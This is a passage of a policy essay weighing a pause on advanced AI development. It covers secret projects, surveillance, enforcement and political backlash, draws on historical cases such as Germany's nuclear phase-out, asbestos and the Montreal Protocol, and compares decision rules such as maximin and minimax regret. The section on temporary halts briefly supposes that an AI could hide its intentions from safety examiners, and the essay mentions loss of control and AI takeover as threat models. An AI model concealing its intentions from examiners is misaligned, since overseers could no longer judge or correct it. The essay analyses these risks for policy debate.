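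Another objection is that a pause could come too early. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, quotes the worry that "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Governments may be willing to pause only once, and researchers could learn more from a pause one year before the most dangerous systems appear than from one five years before. But waiting for the best moment is risky when people disagree about how close it is. In the same debate, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance that AI will surpass any human expert before 2029 through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, at above 50%. The researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20%.

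### Secret projects and surveillance

A ban may also lead developers to work in secret, where they would avoid safety inspections and could not easily ask outsiders for help. Researchers who cared least about safety would be the most willing to join them. These projects would start with far fewer chips, but better algorithms would make up for that over time. Carlsmith cites a rate at which the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every 8 months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If the halving time were 5 or 14 months instead, the project with a tenth would take 1.4 or 3.9 years.

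These calculations assume that progress continues at its normal speed. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if fewer people work on AI and fewer chips are available for experiments, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again. He thinks a large group of committed countries could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building an AI capable of ending the world. He is much less confident that this would hold for decades.

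To keep the same level of capability out of reach, regulators would have to tighten the limit on computing power as algorithms improved. If the limit halved every eight months, it would fall to an eighth of its original level after two years and to about 1/33,000 after ten. A rule that at first covered a few giant data centres could end up covering small groups of machines in offices and universities.

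This makes the warning about surveillance more serious the longer a pause lasts. When Hendrycks called for his pause, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said that enforcing it would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". That seems exaggerated for the first few years, when inspectors could concentrate on the largest data centres. Research on algorithms is much harder to monitor, because a few people can do it without a conspicuous building. Carlsmith says that the surveillance needed to rule it out with high confidence would be "extremely scary", even with AI tools that protect privacy.

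Miotti argues for urgency because monitoring could become impossible within a few years. If so, a ban adopted now would soon face the same problem. Its supporters would have to accept more intrusive enforcement, restrict chip improvements, or use the time to find a safe way to end the ban.

### A temporary halt becomes permanent

Governments sometimes extend temporary bans, and critics warned in 2023 that a pause on AI could last indefinitely. If the law required proof that a new system was safe, developers might never be able to provide it, because an AI could hide its intentions even from careful examiners. The overhang would also grow every year, making officials more afraid to lift the pause. People who opposed AI for other reasons, such as the loss of jobs, would have an interest in keeping the pause in place.

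The blogger wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks that the market could make a halt permanent even if the law did not. Investment has driven much of AI's recent progress, and investors are easily scared off. A pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long slump in funding, after which progress would depend on the slow improvement of chips. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than accepting a moderate existential risk.

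Grace thinks a very long halt is unlikely. She compares people who worry about one to someone on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters say, later generations will not forget about it, and she sees no reason to trust them less than people today to decide when to restart. The slump that wolajacy describes would also end more easily if chips kept getting cheaper, because each new attempt would need less money.

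A permanent halt would also leave people exposed for longer to dangers other than AI. If these pose a risk of 0.1% a year, the total risk over a century is about 9.5%. If a safe superintelligence would have removed these dangers, a century-long ban would increase overall risk if the risk from AI were 5%, but reduce it if the risk from AI were 25%.

The fear that a pause would become permanent and the fear that it would create an overhang also partly offset each other. An overhang can cause a sudden jump only if the pause ends, and a pause that ends after two years does not lose a century of benefits. It is reasonable to worry about both, but an estimate of *h* should not include the full harm of each.

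Carlsmith wants to avoid both by restraining development through a series of decisions instead of one long stop. Regulators would allow each new stage once developers had met a safety standard, and would weigh the danger of continuing against the danger of waiting. Pacing, a milder approach, follows similar reasoning.

### Enforcement by force

A treaty also needs a way to respond if a country expels inspectors and starts building advanced AI. Sanctions may be enough, but the airstrikes that Yudkowsky accepted in his 2023 Time article could start a war between nuclear powers. Bombing a data centre in a small country would be much less likely to start a world war than bombing one in China or the United States.

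The threat of force might also prevent a race without any treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes that countries restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. This needs no new institution, because rivals already have reasons to spy on and disrupt each other. But Carlsmith considers it dangerously unstable, since it would stop working if one country learned to defend its projects. A government that expected to lose the power to sabotage a rival might also attack while it still could.

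An unrestrained AI race also carries a risk of war. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that adversaries may take extreme preventive action against the United States if they believe, even wrongly, that its AI will dramatically shift the balance of power. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States show these adversaries it would not use powerful AI to threaten them. A fair estimate of *h* should therefore count only the war risk that enforcement adds to the risk from an unrestrained race, and subtract the risk of any war that a treaty would prevent.

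Carlsmith mentions that countries could make the threat more credible by agreeing to build approved data centres in places that are easy to attack, so that they could destroy each other's if the agreement collapsed. This might let them trust each other with less inspection, but it would also give a government that wanted to cheat a reason to strike first.

### A defeat that discredits milder rules

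Leicht's main objection is political. Politicians from the left and the populist right may agree on a pause, but moderates who could block it distrust ideas that come from both extremes. Within hours of the data-centre bill's introduction, Democratic moderates called the idea "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht fears other politicians will now condemn a pause to show they are not against technology. Campaigners often hope that a radical demand will make a moderate one look reasonable, but Leicht sees no moderates offering a gentler version of a pause.

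Passing a bill to pause AI could be worse than failing to pass one. People worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies outnumber those worried about extinction, so the bill would probably reflect their priorities. Politicians facing an election would take credit for a national halt and leave an international treaty for later. That would produce the one-country pause that Leicht considers most likely to backfire.

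Whether campaigning for a pause is still worthwhile depends on how likely it is to lead to a verified treaty or only a national halt. Suppose the default risk of catastrophe is 30%. A verified treaty prevents half of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen but causes one in 5% of the cases that would have been safe, which leaves a risk of 18.5%. A national halt prevents 10% and causes one in 10% of the safe cases, which leaves 34%. If a campaign has a 20% chance of producing the treaty and a 30% chance of producing only the national halt, it lowers the overall risk to 28.9%. If the chance of the treaty is only 5% and the chance of the national halt is still 30%, the campaign raises the risk to 30.6%.

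Leicht's account of moderate opposition supports his prediction that the bill would struggle, but he gives less evidence that it has harmed milder rules. He says that work on transparency and safety reporting rules is "going pretty well". Moderation does not seem to have protected such rules either, since Hendrycks says companies blocked them before he asked for anything stronger. Support for a ban has also spread beyond two politicians. Miotti counts more than 150 lawmakers in the UK and Canada who have called for binding limits on superintelligence, up to a ban. This is still far from the agreement between the United States and China that a treaty would need.

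### What a verified treaty would remove, and what it would add

If all the main AI powers joined a treaty and could check each other's compliance, careful companies could stop without losing their lead to careless ones. Developers could not escape the rules by moving to another member country, and a government could support restraint at home without giving its main rival an advantage. Limits on chips would remove the hardware part of the overhang. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis suggest that governments build the technical means for a coordinated halt in advance. This would make a treaty quicker to enforce, and governments could do it before they agreed that a halt was necessary.

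A treaty would not stop algorithms from improving in secret, and verification would do little about research that needs few chips. Unlike a pause by a single company, a treaty would also create the problems of inspecting other countries and dealing with any that refused to join or broke the rules.

Ending the halt safely would be harder too. Within one country, a neutral regulator can examine a company's secrets and approve its next model without building AI itself. An international body would employ people from rival states, and each government would fear that its algorithms would leak to the others or to secret projects. Countries could share all their research, but the leader would give up its advantage and might be level with its rivals if the treaty collapsed. They could put all development into one joint project, but whoever controlled it might gain more power than any government has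 ever had, and this concentration of power is Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint. A treaty that forbade all progress would postpone these choices for a few years, but its members would have to make them before anyone could legally build a more powerful system.

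## What do past cases of inaction and overreaction show?

Critics of an AI pause predict that its side effects would do great harm, and supporters predict that continuing development would do more. There is no track record to support either prediction, but governments have reacted strongly to other dangers or ignored them for decades, and researchers have estimated the effects of some of those choices.

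### Closing reactors after Fukushima

In early 2011, Germany had 17 nuclear reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity. On 11 March, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant. About 250,000 Germans joined protests, and Angela Merkel's government took eight older reactors offline for what it said would be three months. By the summer, it had decided to close those eight for good and the other nine by 2022. The accident had changed how people saw the danger of German reactors, which were no more dangerous than before.

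Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used a machine-learning model to predict each power plant's output with and without the reactor closures. They trained it on hourly data about plants, demand, weather and fuel prices. The closures cut nuclear output by an average of 53 terawatt-hours a year up to 2017. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of those terawatt-hours, imports about 10 and gas about 8. Using published estimates of the harm from each plant's pollution, they calculated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at $12 billion a year, mostly from those deaths.

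The death toll is less certain than the switch to coal. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from air-pollution monitors near the plants instead, their estimate of the cost of the deaths fell from $8.7 billion a year to $4.3 billion, which implies roughly 540 deaths. The later journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimates the total cost at €3–8 billion a year.

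The closures also made a nuclear accident less likely. In the first version of their paper, Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the closures to be worth their cost. They assumed that the policy brought the closures forward by ten years, so that it cost about $250 billion in total by 2032. A Fukushima-scale accident might cost $750 billion, so the chance of one in Germany over the 21 years to 2032 would have to be about 33%. They cite an estimate that the world's reactors have an even chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had under 4% of those reactors, which implies a chance of about 1% at most over the same 21 years. Even if the policy cost only €3 billion a year, the break-even probability would be about 10%.

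Closing reactors did lower the risk of a nuclear accident, so this was not backfiring in the strict sense. The harm came from what replaced them.

The phase-out's effect on emissions may also have faded. Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out*, compared Germany with a mix of other European countries with nuclear power, weighted to match Germany's emissions before the phase-out. At first, Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels fell more slowly than those of the mix. The gap began to close in 2017 and had gone by 2023, mainly because renewable energy grew faster in Germany. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, reach a much less reassuring conclusion. They calculate that without the shutdowns, fossil fuels would have supplied about 27% of German electricity instead of the 47% reported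 for 2023.

The effect of Germany's nuclear phase-out depends on whether the country would have built as many wind and solar farms if it had kept its reactors. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* argues that the phase-out sped up this investment and helped make clean technology cheaper worldwide, so it did not raise emissions overall. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed a large effect of this kind on Germany's own power supply, their estimate of the phase-out's cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion a year. Later growth in renewables also could not undo the deaths of the early years.

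Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident, and electricity became more expensive as power companies burned more imported fuel. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. According to Jarvis and colleagues, the study found that people used less energy and that deaths increased substantially in very cold weather. Neidell and colleagues estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014, and concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident.

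That conclusion does not settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because nobody can count the accidents it might have prevented. Some of the concern about Japan's reactors was justified. According to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), it emerged in January 2026 that the operator of the Hamaoka plant had falsified data on earthquake resistance. The company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there in September.

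Japan has nevertheless been able to restart 15 reactors, because it kept many in place while regulators reviewed their safety. One that restarted in January 2026 had been idle for almost 14 years. Germany instead began dismantling its plants. DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026) reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz regrets the exit but says it is impossible to reverse. To reverse it, he would also need votes in parliament from a far-right party he refuses to work with. His environment minister, from another party, defends the exit because nuclear power still depends on subsidies.

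### The swine flu vaccine

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918 and 1919. According to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, officials were alarmed because new strains usually appeared late in one flu season and returned as an epidemic in the next, and every previous one had caused a major epidemic. Some scientists also believed, on weaker evidence, that epidemics came every 11 years and that deadly strains returned after 60 or 70 years. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate all 200 million Americans and set aside $135 million for the vaccine.

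Buying the vaccine was reasonable given what officials knew. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 people in the country and cost it about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, the vaccine would pay for itself if the probability of a pandemic was above about 7%, not counting the cost of giving the injections or any side effects.

One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The advisory committee never properly discussed this. According to some accounts, the head of the Center for Disease Control and a few others rejected it during a break because they worried that distributing the vaccine would take too long. They had some reason to worry, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks.

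The swine flu pandemic that US officials feared in 1976 never came. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials stopped the campaign that December, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Schonberger and colleagues (1979) compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people and estimated that the vaccine caused just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or almost 400 in all. Some of those patients died. Storing the vaccine until the virus returned would have avoided these cases, but if it had returned, many more people could have died because of the delay. The planners' clearest mistake was failing to compare the risks of vaccinating and waiting openly before they chose.

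### Iraq and the "one percent doctrine"

In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes how US Vice President Dick Cheney reacted in November 2001 to reports that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. Cheney said that even if the chance was only 1%, the government had to treat it as "a certainty in terms of our response".

Treating a 1% risk as a certainty can make a harmful measure look helpful. The drastic measure from the earlier example raises the risk from 1% to about 30%, but someone who assumes the risk is already 100% will think the measure cuts it to 40%.

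Suskind argues that this way of thinking shaped the Bush administration's foreign policy, including the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies had judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. United Nations inspectors returned in November and had found no stockpiles by the time of the invasion. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991.

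*Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (Hagopian et al., 2013) estimated about 405,000 more deaths than the pre-war death rate would have produced, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 48,000 to 751,000. The estimate comes from a survey of 2,000 randomly chosen households about family deaths before and after the invasion. If the war's aim was to reduce terrorism, it probably also backfired. In 2006, US intelligence agencies judged that it was "cultivating supporters for the global jihadist movement".

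However, the doctrine may not explain the war. Officials defended the invasion by claiming to be sure about the weapons, not by arguing that a small chance was enough, so the case is at least as much a warning about false confidence as about acting on a small chance. Under either reading, the invasion ended inspections that offered a way to learn more without starting a war.

### Asbestos and leaded petrol

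The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a report on 14 hazards, dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, when British factory inspectors noticed that its dust was injuring workers. In 1955, the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that heavily exposed workers had a high rate of lung cancer, and by 1960 doctors in South Africa had linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999. Because mesothelioma can take decades to appear, it still kills more than 2,000 people in Britain each year.

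The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. Heerings (1999) estimated that a ban in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved around €19 billion in clean-up and compensation costs. The estimate assumes that safer materials would have been available by then and that people would have obeyed the ban.

Leaded petrol, the subject of a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume, had an early warning too. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. In 1924, workers making the additive died of lead poisoning. In 1926, an official US committee found no good grounds for a ban but called for further research, most of which the lead industry funded. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed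 to reduce other pollution. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between surveys in the late 1970s and around 1990.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) combined blood surveys with records of petrol use to estimate how much lead Americans had absorbed as children. They calculated that this exposure had lowered the IQ of the population alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. The total depends on how much a given amount of lead lowers IQ, and on estimates of exposure before the surveys began. But ethanol could have done much of the same job as lead in engines, so an earlier ban would have been fairly cheap.

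According to the European Environment Agency, such delays happen because the costs of prevention are usually immediate, easy to see and borne by particular people, while the costs of doing nothing are more uncertain, arrive later and are spread across many people. For example, a company knows what a ban on its product would cost, but a child who does slightly worse at school because of lead has no way of knowing the cause.

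### How many alarms were false?

Opponents of early regulation often say that it leads governments to fight imaginary dangers. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner tested this in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007) by searching the literature and interviewing experts for alleged examples, and found 88. Hansen and Tickner's later chapter in the agency's 2013 volume explains how they sorted these cases.

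A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and scientists had since concluded, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases qualified: the swine flu campaign, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow irradiated food, and extra planting of maize to guard against a blight that did not return. About a third of the 88 dangers were real, and the evidence on another third was still unclear.

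Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their evidence against the critics who supplied the examples is strong, because most of those examples were wrong. But it does not show that only 4 in 88 precautions are mistaken, because the 88 were a collection of disputed cases, not a sample of regulations, and a third of them had no verdict. Among the cases that were either real dangers or proven false alarms, about one in eight was a false alarm.

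Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm also leaves out much of the harm that strong reactions do. It excludes panics that never led to regulation, such as the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine that lowered vaccination rates in Britain. It excludes cases where the danger was real but the response created another. Hansen and Tickner defend the long halt in American nuclear construction by citing accidents, waste and cost, without counting deaths from the coal and gas that power companies burned instead. Even Germany's nuclear phase-out would not be a false alarm by their definition, since nuclear accidents do happen.

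US regulation of nitrites in cured meat shows how to handle a trade-off between two risks. Nitrites prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, but can form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978, regulators chose not to ban them and instead required lower levels and an additive that blocks the harmful reaction. Residual nitrite eventually fell to about a fifth of its former level, and the meat stayed just as well protected against botulism.

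### The ozone layer and recombinant DNA

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the hole.

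The Montreal Protocol first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As the evidence grew stronger and substitutes improved, governments tightened this to a complete phase-out by 1996. Poorer countries got more time and a fund to help them pay. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a factory could not move to one of those countries and keep selling to its old customers. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

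To estimate the effect of the Montreal Protocol, Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated an atmosphere in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. No one can check that result directly, and countries might have acted later without the treaty, but the chemistry behind it is well understood. Secret CFC production is also unusually easy to detect, because the gases end up in air that anyone can sample. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply.

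By 1974, biologists had learned to move genes between species, and some feared that they would create bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July, Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers to postpone the most worrying recombinant DNA experiments. Laboratories observed the moratorium, although it had no legal force and no treaty or inspectors behind it. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most work could resume, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years as the feared harms failed to appear.

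Nobody has shown that this moratorium prevented any harm, since the experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared. It placed little burden on researchers and ended on time. Only a few laboratories could do the work, they had few commercial reasons to hurry, and the organisers had promised a meeting to decide what came next. Other halts that were meant to be temporary have lasted. For example, many countries that suspended human cloning later banned it indefinitely.

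### Applying the cases to AI

These cases cannot show how often inaction or overreaction does harm, because people chose them after learning how they ended. The European Environment Agency set out to study missed warnings, although PreventionWeb notes that five of the stories in the agency's 2013 volume show the benefits of responding quickly. Economists had good reason to study Germany because its policy was so abrupt. It would be much harder to list the disasters that quiet precautions prevented or the useful inventions that rules kept anyone from making.

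History also contains no case in which inaction led to human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. If extinction is a real possibility, counting past disasters would therefore make inaction look safer than it is. This doesn't mean that extinction is likely, only that the historical record is weak evidence about its probability, just as four years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence about the next four.

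The known dangers were also easier to study than a loss of control over AI would be. Doctors could count asbestos victims, and chemists could measure CFCs. Asbestos and CFCs had fairly narrow uses, and other products could replace them. A specialised AI system may be a good substitute for a superintelligence in designing proteins, but not in every task people hope a superintelligence would perform.

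The cases are more useful as counterexamples to general claims. The deaths in Germany and Japan are evidence that too much caution can kill people as well as waste money. The Montreal Protocol shows that countries will sometimes give up a profitable technology before the danger is certain, and the recombinant DNA moratorium shows that temporary halts can end.

These cases also suggest that the most important thing to check before a strong reaction is what will replace the restricted activity. Germany replaced nuclear power largely with coal, which is deadlier, whereas the chemicals that replaced CFCs did far less damage to the ozone layer. The corresponding risk in a pause on AI would be that a less careful developer carries on while others stop.

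It also helps to separate steps a government can undo, such as stockpiling vaccine or idling a reactor, from steps it cannot, such as vaccinating people or demolishing the reactor. Finally, a temporary measure needs criteria for lifting it as well as an end date. When Germany suspended its reactors for three months, the government never said what evidence would allow them to reopen, and it made the closure permanent before the three months were up. The biologists at Asilomar met to decide which experiments were safe enough to resume, and the moratorium ended once they agreed.

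## How can one choose without an agreed probability?

Officials cannot tell from past disasters which estimate of the risk from AI is right. They can still work out what each measure would do under several estimates, and then apply a rule that does not require choosing one.

Without a rule, people tend to fall back on habit. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recalls three habits that the economist John Maynard Keynes described. People assume that the future will resemble the present, trust that current prices already reflect what is coming, and copy what most others do. With AI, that means reasoning that no invention has destroyed civilisation yet, that investors seem unworried and that other governments are doing little. Keynes thought such habits were "liable to collapse" because people know so little about the future.

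### Three rules and one table

The table shows the remaining risk of catastrophe under the example measures from the break-even calculation, for default risks of 1%, 20% and 90%. *Regret* is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result available in the same circumstances.

| Measure | Default 1% | Default 20% | Default 90% | Average | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
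| Inaction | 1% | 20% | 90% | 37% | 90% | 51 points |
| Moderate | 1.8% | 16.8% | 72.1% | 30.2% | 72.1% | 33.1 points |
| Drastic | 30.1% | 32% | 39% | 33.7% | 39% | 29.1 points |

*Equal weighting* treats the three estimates as equally likely and picks the moderate measure, which has the lowest average. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, because having no reason to favour one possibility is not evidence that they are all equally likely. The answer also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. If an adviser added a fourth estimate of 95% without any new evidence, the average default risk would rise from 37% to 51.5% and equal weighting would pick the drastic measure instead.

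*Maximin* selects the measure whose worst result is least bad, which here is the drastic one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) traces the rule to work by Abraham Wald in 1950. In this example the worst result always comes from the highest estimate of the default risk, so the other estimates don't affect the choice. If 999 advisers put the default risk at 1% and one put it at 90%, an official who used maximin and took every adviser seriously would still have to choose the drastic measure.

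*Minimax regret* means choosing the measure whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the extra risk compared with the best measure. If the default risk is 1%, inaction is best, and the drastic measure leaves the risk 29.1 percentage points higher. If the default risk is 90%, the drastic measure is best, and the moderate one leaves the risk 33.1 points higher. The rule therefore favours the drastic measure by four points.

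*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, though the two rules agree only in special cases. Here they pick different measures if the highest estimate is 50% instead of 90%. The moderate measure would then leave a risk of 40.5% at worst and the drastic one 35%, so maximin still picks the drastic measure. But the moderate measure's largest regret falls to 5.5 points while the drastic one's stays at 29.1, so minimax regret now picks the moderate measure.

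With the 1% estimate in the table, maximin favours the drastic measure if the highest estimate is above about 42%, while minimax regret favours it only above about 84%. The decision therefore depends heavily on which estimates are included, much as it would otherwise depend on the probabilities assigned to them. An official who leaves out everything above 50% as too eccentric has in effect given those estimates a probability of zero. Under maximin, including 99% because somebody believes it lets that person decide the outcome.

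Under minimax regret, the choice can also depend on options that nobody picks, according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022). Suppose the estimates of the default risk are 1%, 20% and 80%. The moderate measure's largest regret is 26.2 points and the drastic one's is 29.1, so the rule selects the moderate measure. Then suppose an extreme measure is added that would save 80% of the doomed cases but ruin 90% of the safe ones. The rule rejects it because it would raise a 1% risk to 89%. But it would cut an 80% risk to 34%, which improves the best available result in that case and raises the moderate measure's largest regret to 30.2 points. The rule now selects the drastic measure. A lobbyist could therefore change the choice by proposing a measure they expect to be rejected.

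All three rules should at least exclude any measure that does worse than another under every estimate. They would exclude the reckless sabotage campaign in the earlier example, because the moderate measure does better whatever the default risk. None of the three measures in the table does worse than another under every estimate, so the rules can lead to different choices among them.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. One is *ambiguity aversion*, in which people who can't settle on a probability assume an unfavourable one. The other is *risk avoidance*, in which people give bad outcomes extra weight whether or not they know the odds. Better evidence could reassure an ambiguity-averse person by narrowing the range of probabilities, but a risk-avoidant person might want the drastic measure even if everybody agreed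 on a probability of 20%.

Someone with either motive can still take other estimates into account. A cautious official could put some weight on the highest estimate and the rest on the lowest. If the estimates ranged from 1% to 90%, the drastic measure would be the best choice if the 90% estimate got more than about 46% of the weight.

### The precautionary principle

Laws and treaties often express caution through the *precautionary principle*, which has many versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. People must still work out which measures are cost-effective. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature contains a stronger version, under which an activity should not go ahead until people fully understand its potential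 harm.

Some lawyers think the principle already applies to AI. In 2017, the European Parliament called for safety evaluations of AI and robotics that follow the principle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have a duty to regulate AI under international human rights law, because the right to life obliges them to guard against grave threats even when the science is unsettled. It also argues that AI's potential benefits are too great to forgo. This supports regulation in general, but does not show whether a government should choose compulsory testing or a ban.

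In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objected that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. In the example, inaction might allow a catastrophe, and both the moderate and the drastic measure sometimes cause one, so a government that rejected every option that might lead to catastrophe could choose none of the three.

People who find the principle useful may be noticing only some of the dangers. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, summarises Sunstein's explanation. People dislike losses more than they enjoy gains, so they notice the harm a new technology might do more readily than the good they would miss by rejecting it. They also tend to trust what is natural, although tobacco is natural and causes cancer. These tendencies might explain why someone supports a ban on AI without asking what it would do, but they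 are not evidence about whether the ban would help.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. He thinks maximin is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to make people worse off, but he allows four exceptions. Officials may eliminate a worst case if it is very bad and fairly likely, if it is unlikely but bad enough to dominate the expected cost, or if very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis could justify action in these three cases. Maximin is needed as a separate rule only in the fourth, where nobody can assign probabilities at all.

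The scope of a decision can also change what the principle recommends. In a reply to Cappelen and colleagues, Kate Vredenburgh extends the point about dangers that build up slowly. If a government judges each new AI system separately, the benefits may be so large relative to the risk that the principle rules out a ban. If it judges all future systems together, the principle may recommend caution. Vredenburgh points out that looking for a policy that does well on both views does not help, because the two views lead to opposite recommendations. She expects politicians to take the narrow view, as they have often done with climate change.

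### Does AI meet the conditions for maximin?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to say when precaution makes sense, using conditions that John Rawls set for maximin in his theory of justice. Gardiner imagines a choice between option A, which brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, B is the sensible choice. Gardiner would use maximin when four things are true:

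- People have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject could have outcomes they cannot accept.
- The threat is realistic.

AI comes closest to meeting the condition on probabilities. Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. But he thinks total ignorance is rare and that regulators can usually give a range. If everyone agreed that the risk was between 5% and 40%, for instance, the moderate measure would be the best of the three throughout that range, so maximin would not be needed.

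The condition about gains is much harder to meet. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2025), compares economies that use AI only as a tool with economies in which AI agents work autonomously. Giving up autonomous AI until 2045 would make sense only if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. American agencies value a life at $10 million, and at that rate Americans would pay roughly this much to lower everyone's chance of death by 1 to 2.5 percentage points. The gains are therefore too large to ignore, but much smaller than the expected loss from a substantial chance of extinction.

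How much people care about these gains also depends on their values. In Jones's model, someone with a risk aversion of 2 would accept little risk of extinction even for infinite wealth. Such a person nearly meets Gardiner's condition where money is concerned. A patient with a fatal illness does not meet it, because the cautious option guarantees that patient very little.

Human extinction is clearly unacceptable, but using maximin also requires an alternative whose worst case is tolerable, like the slap on the wrist, and a ban may not provide one. On the example figures, the drastic measure leaves at least a 30% risk of catastrophe whatever the default. The table treats that remaining risk as the measure's result. If the result is instead what finally happens to people, all three measures can end in catastrophe, and maximin can rank them only if some of those catastrophes are worse than others,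 for example if a ban risked a war that people would survive.

Hopster, a philosopher who writes about climate uncertainty, says that scholars of the precautionary principle all agree that it applies only to realistic threats, not far-fetched ones. Deciding which threats are realistic requires at least a rough idea of how likely they are, so someone who calls an AI takeover realistic but a war over AI treaties far-fetched has already decided much of the argument.

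Gardiner's own examples also suggest caution about his conditions. He thought that climate change and genetically modified crops met them, and the philosopher Jon Elster made a similar case about nuclear power. Sunstein remarks that the crops and nuclear power now look like badly dated examples. *There is no core to precaution* rejects the search for a formula and argues that a mixture of practices, like those that keep ships safe, captures what people mean by precaution better than any single rule.

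Gardiner's conditions therefore give good support to precautions that cost little and seldom do harm, but weaker support to a ban. Sunstein nevertheless ends by defending strong measures against catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people take too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". That attitude is reasonable if the unnecessary precautions only waste money, but not if they might start a war.

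### Robust decision making

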